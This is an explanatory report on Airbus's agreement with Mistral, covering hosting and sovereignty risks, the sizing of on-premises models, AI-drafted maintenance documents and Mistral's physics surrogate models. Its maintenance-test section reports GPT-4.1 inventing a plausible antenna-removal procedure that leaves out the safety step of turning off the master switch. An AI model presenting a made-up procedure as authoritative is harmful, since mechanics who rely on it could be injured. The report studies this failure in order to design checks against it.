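The contract lets Airbus run Mistral's models almost anywhere, so for each use Airbus has to choose between its own computers, a trusted cloud and Mistral's service. Mistral's service is the quickest way to start but gives Airbus the least control.

Airbus has said that its military tools will run on-premises, but it has not announced where its other Mistral tools will run. In a June article on digital sovereignty, Airbus (2026) called self-hosted and on-premises AI essential for defence work and critical intellectual property. It added that Mistral would complement Google, its partner for "everyday AI". Airbus employees will therefore probably still use an American model in an American cloud for tasks such as writing emails.

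### Three places and four dangers

| Danger | Airbus's own computers | Trusted cloud | Mistral's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign court orders someone to hand over data | The order has to go to Airbus | The order can go to the cloud provider, if the court has power over it | The order can go to Mistral or to a company that hosts its computers |
| A supplier or government cuts off service | Installed models keep running, but updates and new chips may stop | Service may stop, but Airbus can move its copy of the model | Service can stop at once |
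| Data leaks | Airbus depends on its own staff and security | Airbus also depends on the provider's staff and security | Airbus also depends on Mistral's security and its rules for storing data |
| The supplier fails | The model keeps running without updates | The model outlives Mistral, but Airbus has to move if the cloud provider fails | Airbus has to install the model somewhere else |

Airbus assembles aircraft in the United States, so an American court can order it to produce documents even if they are stored on its own servers in Europe. Using its own computers still has an advantage, because Airbus would receive the order itself and could contest it. A cloud provider sometimes has to hand over data without telling the customer.

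Where the models run matters least for leaks. One of the likelier leaks, an assistant showing a restricted drawing to an unauthorized employee, can happen in all three places. A specialist cloud company may also fix security holes faster than a small IT team at a helicopter plant.

With a hosted service, the supplier also sets the rules on data and can change them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, introduced 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model to help detect attacks on the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

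Airbus could sensibly keep military source code on its own computers and drafts of airliner manuals in a trusted cloud. It could use Mistral's service for quick trials of a new model on invented data.

### The American laws at issue

The law that European buyers worry about most is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to comply with an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, so they can't freely search Airbus's designs. But InfoQ's *Airbus Makes Protection from Extraterritorial Law a Scored Criterion in Its Cloud* (2026) pointed out that a data centre in Europe gives no protection if the company running it is subject to US jurisdiction.

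Microsoft admitted this to French senators in 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Airbus Seeks European Cloud Provider to Shield Sensitive Data from US Law* (2025), though some reports wrongly say it did so in court. The CLOUD Act can also apply to a European company that does enough business in the United States. Scaleway and Mistral, both French, are much safer than an American provider in this respect, but they are not immune.

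Encryption only partly protects Airbus's data. If Airbus holds the keys, a provider can hand over only encrypted files. However, a language model needs readable text, so the server's memory normally holds that text while the model processes it. Some newer chips can hide this memory from the provider's staff, but the customer then has to trust the chipmaker, which is usually American.

The US government can cut off a service through sanctions and export controls, while the CLOUD Act gives it access to data. InfoQ cited the case of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions in 2025. Microsoft's president disputed that the company had cut off the account.

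A clearer case came on 12 June 2026, two weeks after Airbus signed with Mistral, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said the order forced it to turn the models off for everyone, including Americans. The government gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

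The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to a company message that Willison (2026) quoted. Nachez, in *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos*, called the restrictions the first known use of export controls on a large language model.

Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could switch to an older one. For many office tasks, switching would be only a nuisance. It would be worse for a support desk that had tested its assistant with one particular model and had an airline waiting for an answer. A support desk running a model on Airbus's own computers could have kept using it.

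France also controls exports, and in principle it could stop Mistral from supporting a military tool at one of Airbus's British sites. It has little reason to, since the French state is a large shareholder in Airbus. Still, Mistral's technology is slightly less "sovereign" for Britain, or even Germany, than for France, because a foreign government could restrict its use.

### From the tender to Scaleway

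Airbus was looking for a trusted cloud before it signed with Mistral. In late 2025 Jestin announced a tender worth more than €50 million over up to ten years, but saw only an 80% chance of finding a suitable provider, Techzine reported. Airbus doubted that European providers were big enough. Jestin was also waiting for European regulators to clarify whether Airbus would be immune to foreign laws.

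The tender opened in January 2026. Nine other companies competed with Scaleway, according to a French press article that a forum user copied out (LV62870 (2026), in *Airbus choisit Scaleway*), so the number is uncertain. Airbus was still evaluating bids in June, when it wrote that it wanted "total immunity" from extraterritorial rules for its most sensitive data.

On 16 July Airbus announced a multi-year agreement with Scaleway, the cloud company of the French telecoms group Iliad. Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported Jestin as saying that Airbus had assessed more than 150 technical and legal requirements. The legal requirements included protection against extraterritorial laws and against a "kill switch", or a cut-off from abroad. Airbus also judged bidders on security, continuity of service and how well they would work with its existing clouds, according to Scaleway (2026).

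Airbus will move about 70 critical applications to Scaleway by the end of 2028. These are the applications it would need to keep running as a "minimum viable company", according to The Next Web's *Airbus is moving its most critical apps off AWS to a French cloud*. They include the software that manages production, customers and design data. The full programme could cover up to 900 applications over five to six years.

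Airbus did not disclose the contract's value. The Next Web put it at more than €50 million, but that was Techzine's figure from before the tender and may be far from the final price.

Airbus would have to move between two and three applications a month to reach 70 by the end of 2028. To reach 900 within five to six years of signing, it would then have to move between 20 and 28 a month. It may get faster with practice, or decide that many of the 900 can stay where they are.

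Mistral's models were already running on Scaleway's computers, and Jestin expected this to speed up Airbus's AI work. This helps because Airbus can use a model there before it has moved all its own software. But AI assistants also need data, and those running at Scaleway may have to fetch it from elsewhere for most of the Mistral contract. The contract may end in May 2031, before even the faster version of the migration is due to finish.

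Some of that data will stay in an American cloud. Airbus is keeping Skywise and a customer-support tool on Amazon Web Services (AWS), The Next Web reported. An assistant asked about a faulty fuel pump might therefore draw on the pump's design, stored at Scaleway, and the airline's maintenance records, stored at AWS. The move would protect the design from an order to Amazon, but not the maintenance records.

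Accounts differ on where the first 70 applications run today. The Next Web, citing The Register, placed them on AWS, while Techzine had described the tender as a way to move applications from Airbus's own computers. Both could be true of different parts of the 900 applications. If The Next Web is right, moving the first 70 off AWS will reduce Airbus's exposure to US law. Moving an application out of Airbus's own data centre would make Airbus more dependent on an outside company, even if that company is French.

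Scaleway also passed a demanding selection in April, when the European Commission named it one of four winners of a tender for sovereign cloud services for EU institutions (European Commission, 2026). ITPro's *Airbus announces cloud deal with Scaleway in digital sovereignty push* put the tender's value at €180 million.

Airbus has not published its 150 requirements or Scaleway's results. A compliance specialist quoted by InfoQ suggested what an auditor should check, including where the provider keeps data and logs, who can log in to give support, who controls the encryption keys and how the customer can leave. Checking these would show more about how well Airbus is protected than knowing where Scaleway is based.

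### The proposed EU law

The EU has no common standard for a sovereign cloud, which helps explain why Airbus wrote its own requirements. The European Commission proposed one on 3 June 2026 as part of a wider law to expand Europe's computing capacity. Three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

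The proposal defines four levels of assurance, which Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarised:

- Level 1 requires infrastructure in the EU.
- Level 2 requires the provider to demonstrate independence from countries outside the EU.
- Level 3 adds conditions on EU ownership, control and staff.
- Level 4 requires full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU.

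These levels would apply to most providers selling cloud services to the public sector (Inside Global Tech, 2026), but would not directly govern Airbus's purchase from Scaleway. However, the Commission could later require companies in some highly critical sectors to assess and reduce their cloud risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The levels might also affect Airbus through its government customers, since the most critical tier includes defence.

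In November 2026 the Act was still a proposal. *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (Euronews, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were pressing for it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry grow. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both have to agree on the text. *Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) reports that several EU organisations support it, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Airbus therefore can't yet use an official EU level to prove that its cloud is sovereign. Level 4 could be hard for anyone to reach with American chips, depending on how strictly the final text defines control of the supply chain.

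### How large a computer Airbus would need

To run a model on-premises, Airbus normally has to fit all of the model's weights into the memory of its AI chips. If each weight is stored in one byte, a model with 24 billion weights needs about 24 GB, and one with 120 billion needs about 120 GB. Using two bytes per weight doubles the memory needed, while using half a byte halves it but may make the answers worse.

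The chips also need working memory. Mistral estimated that an older model with 123 billion weights needs 297 GB at two bytes per weight. The weights take up 246 GB of this, so the estimate allows about 20% extra. The table applies the same allowance to three of Mistral's current models and to the 24-billion-weight example.

| Model | Weights | Memory for weights at one byte each | With 20% extra | Chips that could hold it |
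|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | 14 GB | 17 GB | One with 24 GB |
| 24-billion example | 24 billion | 24 GB | 29 GB | One with 48 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 119 GB | 143 GB | Two with 80 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 1,260 GB | Eight with 180 GB |

With Small 4, Mistral's Small model no longer fits on a single ordinary 80 GB AI chip unless its weights are compressed to half a byte each. Mistral's *Models Overview* lists no current general-purpose Mistral model between the 14-billion-parameter Ministral and Small 4. A site with only one such chip must therefore compress Small 4, use an older Mistral model or accept a much smaller one.

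Small 4 and Large 4 are "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide many of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each fragment of text. Small 4 has 128 groups and uses four at a time, so it uses only about 6 billion of its weights per fragment, according to the reference article *Mistral AI*. Large 4 uses 49 billion. Using only some of the weights saves a lot of computation but hardly any memory, because the next fragment may need different groups.

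The 20% allowance can also be far too small, because the chips store some intermediate results for every fragment of text in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. A 24-billion-weight model with 40 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each fragment, at two bytes per number, uses about 164 kilobytes per fragment. An engineer who gives the model 30,000 fragments, perhaps 50 pages of a manual, uses about 4.9 GB. Ten engineers doing this at once use 49 GB, about twice as much as the weights. Together with the weights, that comes to about 73 GB, so a 48 GB chip that easily holds the model would be too small.

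New models can quickly become too large for an existing server. Mistral says Large 3, which it released in December 2025, has 675 billion weights and runs at one byte per weight on a single server of Nvidia H200 chips. Eight of those chips have 1,128 GB of memory in total. Large 4 came out ten months later, and its weights alone would leave less than 80 GB free. Airbus could compress the model or buy a newer server, but it would have to do so at every isolated site it wanted to upgrade. The most secure sites may therefore end up with the smallest or oldest models.

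### Whether Mistral is a sovereign supplier

The hardest objection to answer is Mistral's dependence on American chips. It trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). If the United States stopped selling such chips to Europe, the ones already there would keep working, so Airbus's existing assistants would not shut down immediately. But Mistral would struggle to train better models, and Airbus would struggle to replace broken servers. A European rival would have the same problem, so this dependence is more a reason to doubt the "sovereign" label than a reason to choose another supplier.

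Mistral's American investors are a weaker objection. A minority shareholder normally can't retrieve a customer's files, and a US order to BlackRock would not give investigators access to Airbus's data. A takeover would be more serious. Belfiore (2026) reports in *On ne rend pas un pays souverain en lui livrant une boîte* that the French provider Clever Cloud has devised one remedy, a clause that gives a European public body access to its technical resources if the company comes under non-European control. A similar clause would suit Airbus, though access to Mistral's systems would be of limited use without people who know how to run them.

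An American data centre operator is also involved in one of Mistral's sites. The risk depends on what the operator does. A company that provides only the building, power and cooling can't normally read what is on the servers, but it could switch them off. Mistral AI promised "direct control over capacity" at its new 10-megawatt site in Les Ulis, near Paris. That would help with shortages of computing power, but controlling capacity doesn't mean owning the building. Airbus can avoid this problem by running the models on its own computers or at Scaleway.

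European institutions already accept some American technology in services they call sovereign. A group led by the Belgian company Proximus was another winner of the Commission's cloud tender. It uses services from Mistral and from S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud.

Another objection is that Airbus doesn't need a contract to run models that anyone can download. Mistral released Large 4's weights in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Chinese companies also publish strong models, and Mistral hosts several of them. If sovereignty only meant control over where a model runs, Airbus could run one of those models on a computer in Toulouse without paying anyone for it.

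But some models that are free to download are not free for every company to use. Mistral's Medium 3.5 has open weights, but its licence makes exceptions for companies above a revenue threshold, according to Thunder Compute, which sells computing power. Airbus is almost certainly above that threshold. Mistral also planned a custom licence for Large 4, Franzen reported. A paid contract gives Airbus clear permission, which a company of its size would want before building hundreds of tools.

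Airbus is also paying for technical support and custom training. A downloaded model comes without support staff to contact when it misreads a wiring diagram, and it has not been trained on Airbus's private documents. Airbus could do the custom training itself, but Mistral's researchers have the advantage of knowing how they trained the original model.

Controlling when its models change may prove just as useful to Airbus. Mistral released Medium 3.5 in April 2026, and by November it was on the company's list of deprecated and retired models. Customers of the hosted service have to follow that schedule. With its own copy, Airbus could keep the same model for years, so a tool it has tested would not start behaving differently. But it would also have to fix the old model's faults without much help.

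Mistral can make Airbus fairly independent in running the models it already has, but much less independent in getting better ones. Airbus could test whether it can run its current models without Mistral by blocking all connections to the company for a month and seeing which of its assistants still worked.

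## Writing technical documents and assisting engineers

Airbus's plans under the agreement are clearest for technical documents, though it has published no results. It wants to automate the production of these documents for airliners and helicopters, and Pooja Narayan's remarks to Dubois in June suggest a particular focus on maintenance documents. The "ad-hoc support" that Airbus plans for its engineers presumably means answering questions and drafting text as needed.

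Neither company has said which documents will be automated first or how much of the writing a model would do. "Automation" could mean a rough draft for a technical writer to rework, or a nearly finished page that needs only a signature. Faury's remark that people will validate the documents fits both. The difference matters for safety because someone who only signs a page may not understand the task as well as a writer who has to rework the draft.

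Airbus Helicopters has plenty of documentation and support work to automate. It supplies flight manuals, maintenance manuals and catalogues of parts and tools for both standard and customised helicopters, according to Airbus' *Technical publications*. Its technical support department gets an estimated 30,000 queries a year, or about 120 per working day, according to AirMed&Rescue's *Airbus Helicopters uses AI to improve technical support*. But the department already searches its records with AI-based software from Sinequa, a supplier Airbus Helicopters has used since 2013, so Mistral's models have to beat a decent search engine.

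### From a design change to a manual page

Suppose Airbus strengthens the four bolts that hold a hydraulic pump in place. The old bolts needed a torque of 24 newton-metres (N·m) and the new ones need 30. The factory fits the new bolts from aircraft number 9501 onwards. These details are invented, but the problem is ordinary. A mechanic replacing the pump needs the right torque for the aircraft in the hangar.

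A technical writer first has to find every instruction that the change affects. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that work on one connector in the A320's anti-skid system required 62 sections of the maintenance manual and 11 other documents. An exact search for the old part number will find every page that contains it, but will miss a page that mentions only "pump attachment bolts". A language model with retrieval can help by suggesting passages that describe the same thing in other words. The writer should then confirm the list.

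The new instruction has to fit a standard structure. S1000D, an international specification, divides technical publications into data modules, which are self-contained units such as one procedure or one description. Each module has a code and is stored in a shared database. According to S1000D's website, one part of the module holds the contents, and another holds the information for managing its quality checks and which products it applies to. Civil airliner projects traditionally followed a different standard, ATA 100, according to S1000D's history. ATA 100's successor, iSpec 2200, covers the content, structure and electronic exchange of maintenance information, according to A4A's *iSpec 2200* (2025).

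If the page is structured, the language model can write the sentence with an empty field for the torque value, and ordinary software can fill the field from the design database. This keeps the model from entering the wrong number.

The documents must follow Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English owned by ASD, the European aerospace and defence industry association. Airlines asked for it because most of them came from countries where English was not the first language. It has 53 writing rules and about 900 approved general words, and companies can add their own technical terms. Instructions are written as commands with any condition first, so a mechanic reads "if the pump is hot" before touching the pump.

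An engineer might write: "New bolts should be torqued to 30 once the pump's in, making sure the system's been depressurised." In Simplified Technical English, this could become: "Make sure that there is no pressure in the hydraulic system. Put the pump in position. Install the four bolts. Tighten the bolts to 30 N·m." The rewrite also moves the safety step to the beginning because it must be done first.

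Language models are well suited to this kind of rewriting, and conventional software can check much of the result. For example, it can check that descriptive sentences have no more than 25 words, the limit given in TechScribe's *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English*. Language models can produce unapproved English, so their output needs more checking than that of the software described in *Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation* (1994), which built sentences from grammar rules and so could produce only approved English.

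Checking the language isn't enough, however, because a sentence can follow all 53 rules and still give the mechanic the wrong torque for the new bolts. ASD's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists good technical knowledge of the equipment among the things a writer needs, and ASD does not certify any checking tool.

The publisher also has to specify which aircraft the instruction applies to. Aircraft 9501 and later leave the factory with the new bolts, but an airline might fit them to an older aircraft after a service bulletin, so both versions of the instruction have to stay available. S1000D's data modules make this easier because, according to guidance from NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, a publisher can produce manuals for different variants from the same data. The configuration record for aircraft 9340 shows whether it has the new bolts, and a language model should not guess this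 from the surrounding text. The model could help afterwards by explaining to a reviewer how the two versions differ, while ordinary comparison software lists every changed character.

Before release, more software checks the files. A publication can pass several structural checks and still fail because an illustration or module it refers to is missing, according to Docuneering's *News & Blogs* (2026). People then verify the instruction itself, at a desk, on the product or both. PTC's *Verification Page*, from a manual for publishing software, lists all three options. For a new torque value, comparing the page with the drawing may be enough. If the order of the steps has changed, somebody should try them on a real pump, because a drawing may not clearly show that a pipe blocks the fourth bolt.

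An authorised person then approves the page. A model could help by listing each change next to its source, but the decision should stay with someone who is accountable for it.

### Four errors and how to spot them

| Error | How it might look on the pump page | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | "Tighten the bolts to 28 N·m", a figure in neither version | Compare each number and unit with the design database |
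| Wrong aircraft variant | 30 N·m for aircraft 9340, which still has the old bolts | Look up the aircraft's configuration record |
| Superseded source | 24 N·m for aircraft 9600, citing last year's page | Check that each cited page is the current revision |
| Missing warning | The right torque, but nothing about releasing the hydraulic pressure | Compare the draft with a list of warnings required for the task |

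An invented value is the easiest error to catch, because 28 N·m does not appear in any source. A value for the wrong variant or from a superseded source is harder to catch, because the number is genuine and a reviewer who checks the citation will find it on a real page and feel reassured. A missing warning is also hard to notice, because every sentence on the page may be correct.

### Tests on maintenance documents

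The most informative recent test used the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a single-engine light aircraft much simpler than any Airbus airliner. Ha and colleagues built a retrieval assistant for the manual and tested its search with 400 questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and reference answers, and two researchers and two certified technicians checked them.

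The search ranked the right page first 69% of the time and in the top five 93% of the time. It did best on questions about specifications, such as torque values, always ranking the right page in the top five. For questions about diagrams, it ranked the right page first only 47% of the time. This would be a serious weakness for an Airbus assistant that had to find wiring diagrams.

For 100 of the questions, the researchers gave the top five pages to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had it write an answer. Asked for the torque range of a half-inch steel tube fitting, the model correctly gave 450 to 500 inch-pounds and cited the table. The answers averaged 87% for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, which is not the share that were correct. The correct torque answer also scored 87%, and the same sentence with a wrong number would probably have scored almost as well.

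In one failure, GPT-4.1 left out a safety step. The question was about removing a radio antenna, and the search returned a diagram of the antenna on page 338 but missed the instructions on page 337. GPT-4.1 made up a fluent, plausible five-step procedure that began with disconnecting the antenna's cable. The real procedure begins with turning off the aircraft's master switch and ends with disconnecting the cable. A better model might have refused to answer, but it could not have recovered the real procedure from the five pages the search returned.

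*Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) reports a related problem with the manual for a Lycoming piston engine. The search treated each page separately, so it missed the part of the cylinder removal procedure that continued on the next page. Fetching the neighbouring pages along with each result should help in both cases. Retrieving whole data modules would be better still, which gives Airbus an advantage wherever its manuals are already divided into them.

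In another part of the engine test, GPT-4.1 wrote the procedure, and separate software looked up the tools for it in a fixed table that the researchers had compiled from the manual and the parts catalogue. The tools were right for six of eight questions, including the one with the incomplete procedure. For the other two, the software returned too few tools because it had to choose the table entry from loosely worded text and misjudged how much of the manual the question covered. Ha and Islam recommend a fixed format for the model's answers, which seems the right remedy. Eight questions are too few to give a useful error rate.

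Airliner maintenance is harder. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) assembled nearly 8,000 multiple-choice questions on civil aviation maintenance in *CAMB*, and the language models they tested got 60% to 70% right. Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. Reasoning step by step did not help the tested models much, partly because they lacked the necessary knowledge, which retrieval could supply.

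Zhang and colleagues also found that the search models retrieval depends on are good at finding text with a similar meaning but less good at finding a particular fact. The instructions for the old and new pump bolts mean almost the same thing, so a search by meaning could easily return the wrong one. The software should first use the aircraft's serial number to exclude pages that don't apply, then search the rest by meaning.

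A retrieval assistant can run on a small computer. *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management* describes one that ran entirely on an Nvidia device with 8 GB of memory and answered questions about US aviation authority documents in roughly 4 to 10 seconds. It scored 0.83 on average for keeping to the evidence it retrieved, but a mechanic couldn't use that average to identify which answers to distrust.

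Neither Ha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a Mistral model, so their results are better evidence of which kinds of errors Airbus is likely to see than of how often it will see them.

### Support during development, testing and certification

Engineers' questions vary more than manual pages do. A designer might ask which requirements mention the pump's maximum temperature. A test engineer might ask whether anyone has seen a certain vibration before, and a certification engineer might need the reports that show compliance with a particular rule. A retrieval assistant suits all of them because the engineer can open and read the documents it cites.

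Relying on an assistant is riskier when its answer is "no". If an engineer asks whether a pump has ever exceeded 110°C in a test and the assistant finds no such case, its search may have missed a report, and the engineer cannot check the answer by opening a document. For a question like this, the assistant should query the recorded temperatures and show the engineer which tests the query covered.

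In certification, the newest version of a rule may be the wrong one, because an aircraft generally has to meet the rules in force when its manufacturer applied for approval, with some exceptions. An assistant therefore needs a fixed list of the rules and versions that apply to each project. It could then match each rule to test reports and point out gaps, while engineers and the authority decide whether the evidence is good enough. Researchers have begun to build assistants for this kind of work. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) describes one for unmanned aircraft.

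Writing a new engineering document is harder than finding an old one. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems engineering documents written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude with an expert's, and catalogued the models' failures. The documents were for Bulldog, a fictional ground vehicle for detecting and neutralising threats such as landmines. The models are old, and Bulldog is a teaching case that is probably much tidier than a real aircraft programme. But Airbus could use the same method on a finished project by giving a model the original inputs and asking engineers to compare its documents with the ones they used.

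### How many errors get past two checks

Suppose a model writes 10,000 drafts and 2% of them, or 200, contain a wrong value. A reviewer who catches 90% of these misses 20. If an automatic number check first catches 80% of the 200, 40 remain, and the reviewer misses four. These rates are illustrative, since Airbus has not published any.

The reviewer will leave only four errors if those that get past the software are no harder for the reviewer to catch than the others. This is unlikely, because both would easily notice 300 N·m in place of 30, while values from the wrong variant or an old page look right to both. Such values would make up a larger share of the 40 errors that remain after the software's check. If the reviewer catches only half of those 40, 20 get through, the same number as without the automatic check.

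Reviewers can also become less careful if they trust the automatic check. Without it, one draft in 50 has a wrong value, so a reviewer who reads 25 a day would see one about every two days. With the check, it would be one in 250, or about one every two working weeks. It is hard to read carefully for two weeks without finding anything, especially when the software has marked every page as correct. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 90% to 70%, 12 errors would get through instead of four. If it fell below 50%, the manuals would contain more errors than if Airbus had never added the check.

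False alarms can make reviewers trust the check too little. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct drafts, it raises 490 false alarms along with the 160 correct ones. About three out of four alarms would then be false, and reviewers might start dismissing them without checking the drafts.

Airbus can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many they find. It could also have reviewers look up the torque themselves before they see the draft. The number check should read the design database directly, because checking against the same outdated page the model used would confirm the mistake. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes an assistant that uses fixed rules to suppress conclusions its evidence doesn't support. Such rules help against invented values, but less so when the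 evidence is out of date.

Human writers make mistakes too, so the assistant's error rate should be compared with that of Airbus's present process, which is also unpublished. Airbus could take 500 past design changes, remove the resulting manual pages from the assistant's document store, and have the assistant draft those pages. Engineers could then compare the drafts with the approved pages and count each kind of error. Outside Airbus, airlines can best judge the results, because they receive the revised manuals and can see whether revisions arrive sooner after a design change and how many pages Airbus later corrects.

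## Faster simulation in aircraft design

Airbus expects AI-driven simulation to help it optimise the design of parts. Mistral's tools for this are surrogate models, which are neural networks that are trained on the results of physics simulations and can then predict new results in seconds. The main one predicted lift and drag well in tests on simulated wings and airliner shapes. These shapes were public ones, not Airbus's, and Airbus has spoken only of exploring the technology.

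### How engineers compute airflow and stress

Suppose an engineer wants to know how much a new wing tip would reduce drag. The engineer starts with the geometry, a 3D model from computer-aided design (CAD) software, and closes every gap in its surface. Software then divides the surrounding air into a mesh of millions of small cells, and the engineer sets the boundary conditions, such as the speed and direction of the oncoming air. Finally, the solver, the program that calculates the airflow, starts from a rough estimate and corrects it repeatedly until the flow equations balance in every cell.

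The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as air. Computing every small eddy around an aircraft would take far too long, so engineers usually solve a simplified form, the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations. These give the average flow and rely on an approximate model of turbulence. RANS is still widely used in industry, according to Zafar's *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* (2026), and a large run may need thousands of rounds of correction. Methods that compute the larger eddies directly are more accurate where air breaks away from the surface, but they need more computation.

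Stress calculations follow the same steps. The mesh divides a bracket into small pieces, the boundary conditions specify where the bolts hold it and where the load pulls on it, and the solver calculates how far each piece moves and how much force the neighbouring pieces exert on it.

A simulation run takes hours to weeks for each design variant, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing physics AI at Mistral* (2026). Mistral sells an alternative to these simulations, but the range is believable. Preparation adds to the wait, because repairing surfaces, meshing and setting boundary conditions take people's time as well as computing time (Cenzato, Karch and colleagues, *Ground-Wing*, 2026). Each design also needs many runs, because engineers want to know its loads at many speeds and angles. A team may therefore compare a handful of wing tips when it would like to compare thousands.

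### What a surrogate model does instead

To build a surrogate, a team first runs the solver on several hundred designs. Training software then gives the network one of these designs, compares the pressures it predicts with the solver's, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. After many rounds, an engineer can enter a new design and get the whole pressure field in one pass.

The surrogate is fast because it doesn't solve the equations, but for the same reason a wrong answer can look just like a right one. A solver calculates how far its equations are from balancing, so an engineer can see when a run has failed, but an ordinary surrogate provides no such warning.

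Mistral's main surrogate is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but it computes physical quantities, such as the pressure at a point on a wing, instead of producing text. Mistral stresses that physics AI is not a language model trained on simulation data.

The surrogate in Mistral's wing study has 7.1 million weights, and Mistral Large 4 has about 150,000 times as many. Airbus could run the surrogate on a single workstation at a secure site, without the servers that Large 4 needs.

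A language model could still help by operating the simulation tools. An engineer might ask an agent for 200 variations on a wing tip, and the agent could create the shapes, run the surrogate on them and list the best. Mistral plans agents of this kind, according to its *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026).

### The purchase of Emmi AI and Airbus's interest

Mistral acquired most of this expertise by buying Emmi AI, a company in Linz, Austria. Emmi AI (2026) announced the sale on 19 May, nine days before Airbus announced its agreement. Emmi AI's team of more than 30 researchers and engineers was to join Mistral that month, and Linz was to become a Mistral office. The Next Web reported that Emmi AI began in December 2024 as an offshoot of Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Austrian company NXAI, and raised €15 million the following April. Neither company gave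 a price in its announcement.

Physics AI appears to have been a late addition to the Airbus agreement, since Airbus had been working with Mistral for about a year before Mistral bought Emmi AI.

Fabrice Valentin, who is in charge of AI strategy for the Airbus group, gave JDN an interview in June. Its headline, *Airbus va explorer le champ très prometteur de l'IA physique avec Mistral* (2026), quotes him as saying that Airbus "will explore the very promising field" of physics AI with Mistral. Almost four weeks earlier, Mistral had posted on X about AI "deployed in production" at Airbus. Valentin's wording suggests that Airbus engineers did not yet rely on the technology.

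The other public statements are no stronger evidence of use. Mistral's introduction to physics AI lists Airbus as a partner, alongside ASML, the engine maker Safran and Siemens Energy. The Next Web called Airbus a "launch customer", which may only mean that it has signed a contract. Neither Airbus nor Mistral has named an aircraft part that a surrogate helped to design, or published a surrogate's accuracy on an Airbus shape.

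The published research also only partly fits Airbus's stated aim. Airbus wrote about optimising parts, which often means making them lighter without making them too weak. The seven papers in Mistral AI's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) deal mainly with airflow, and also with plasma and industrial particle flows. None is mainly about stress in solid parts. The public evidence that Mistral could help with airflow problems, such as a wing's drag, is therefore much better than the evidence that it could help with structural ones, such as a bracket's strength.

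### How AB-UPT works

Mistral's best-known surrogate is AB-UPT (Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer). *NeuralCFD* (Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues, 2025) presented a predecessor, and the Emmi AI team later rewrote the paper around AB-UPT.

The team's main problem was size. In an ordinary transformer, every point exchanges information with every other point, an operation known as attention. A detailed simulation of the air around a car has about 140 million cells, which would mean about 20 million billion pairs. AB-UPT gets round this in five steps:

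1. The geometry branch takes in the shape as a cloud of points, which can come straight from a CAD file. It selects some of them, collects information about the surface near each one, and combines the results into a description of the whole shape.
2. The software picks anchor points at random. The main tests used about 16,000 on the surface and 16,000 in the surrounding air. Each anchor receives information about the shape from the geometry branch.
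3. Surface anchors and air anchors go through separate branches. In each round, the anchors exchange information within their own branch and then with the other branch, because the pressure on a surface depends on the air next to it and the other way round.
4. In the last layers the branches no longer interact. The surface branch predicts pressure and friction. The volume branch predicts the air's pressure, velocity and vorticity, or local spin.
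5. To get a prediction anywhere else, an engineer adds a query point. It receives information from the anchors but sends none back, so adding more query points doesn't change the other predictions.

Using 16,000 anchors reduces the number of pairs for 140 million points by a factor of almost 9,000. The software can also process the query points in batches, so they never have to fit into memory together. These two methods let AB-UPT handle 9 million surface cells and 140 million volume cells on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI. AB-UPT works out the flow using only about 32,000 anchors, then fills in the remaining millions of values. Using more anchors in training improved the predictions only up to about 65,000.

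Bleeker and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by the relative L2 error:

relative L2 error = √Σ(predicted value − solver's value)² ÷ √Σ(solver's value)²

If the solver gives pressures of 3 and 4 at two points and the model predicts 3 and 5, the error is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

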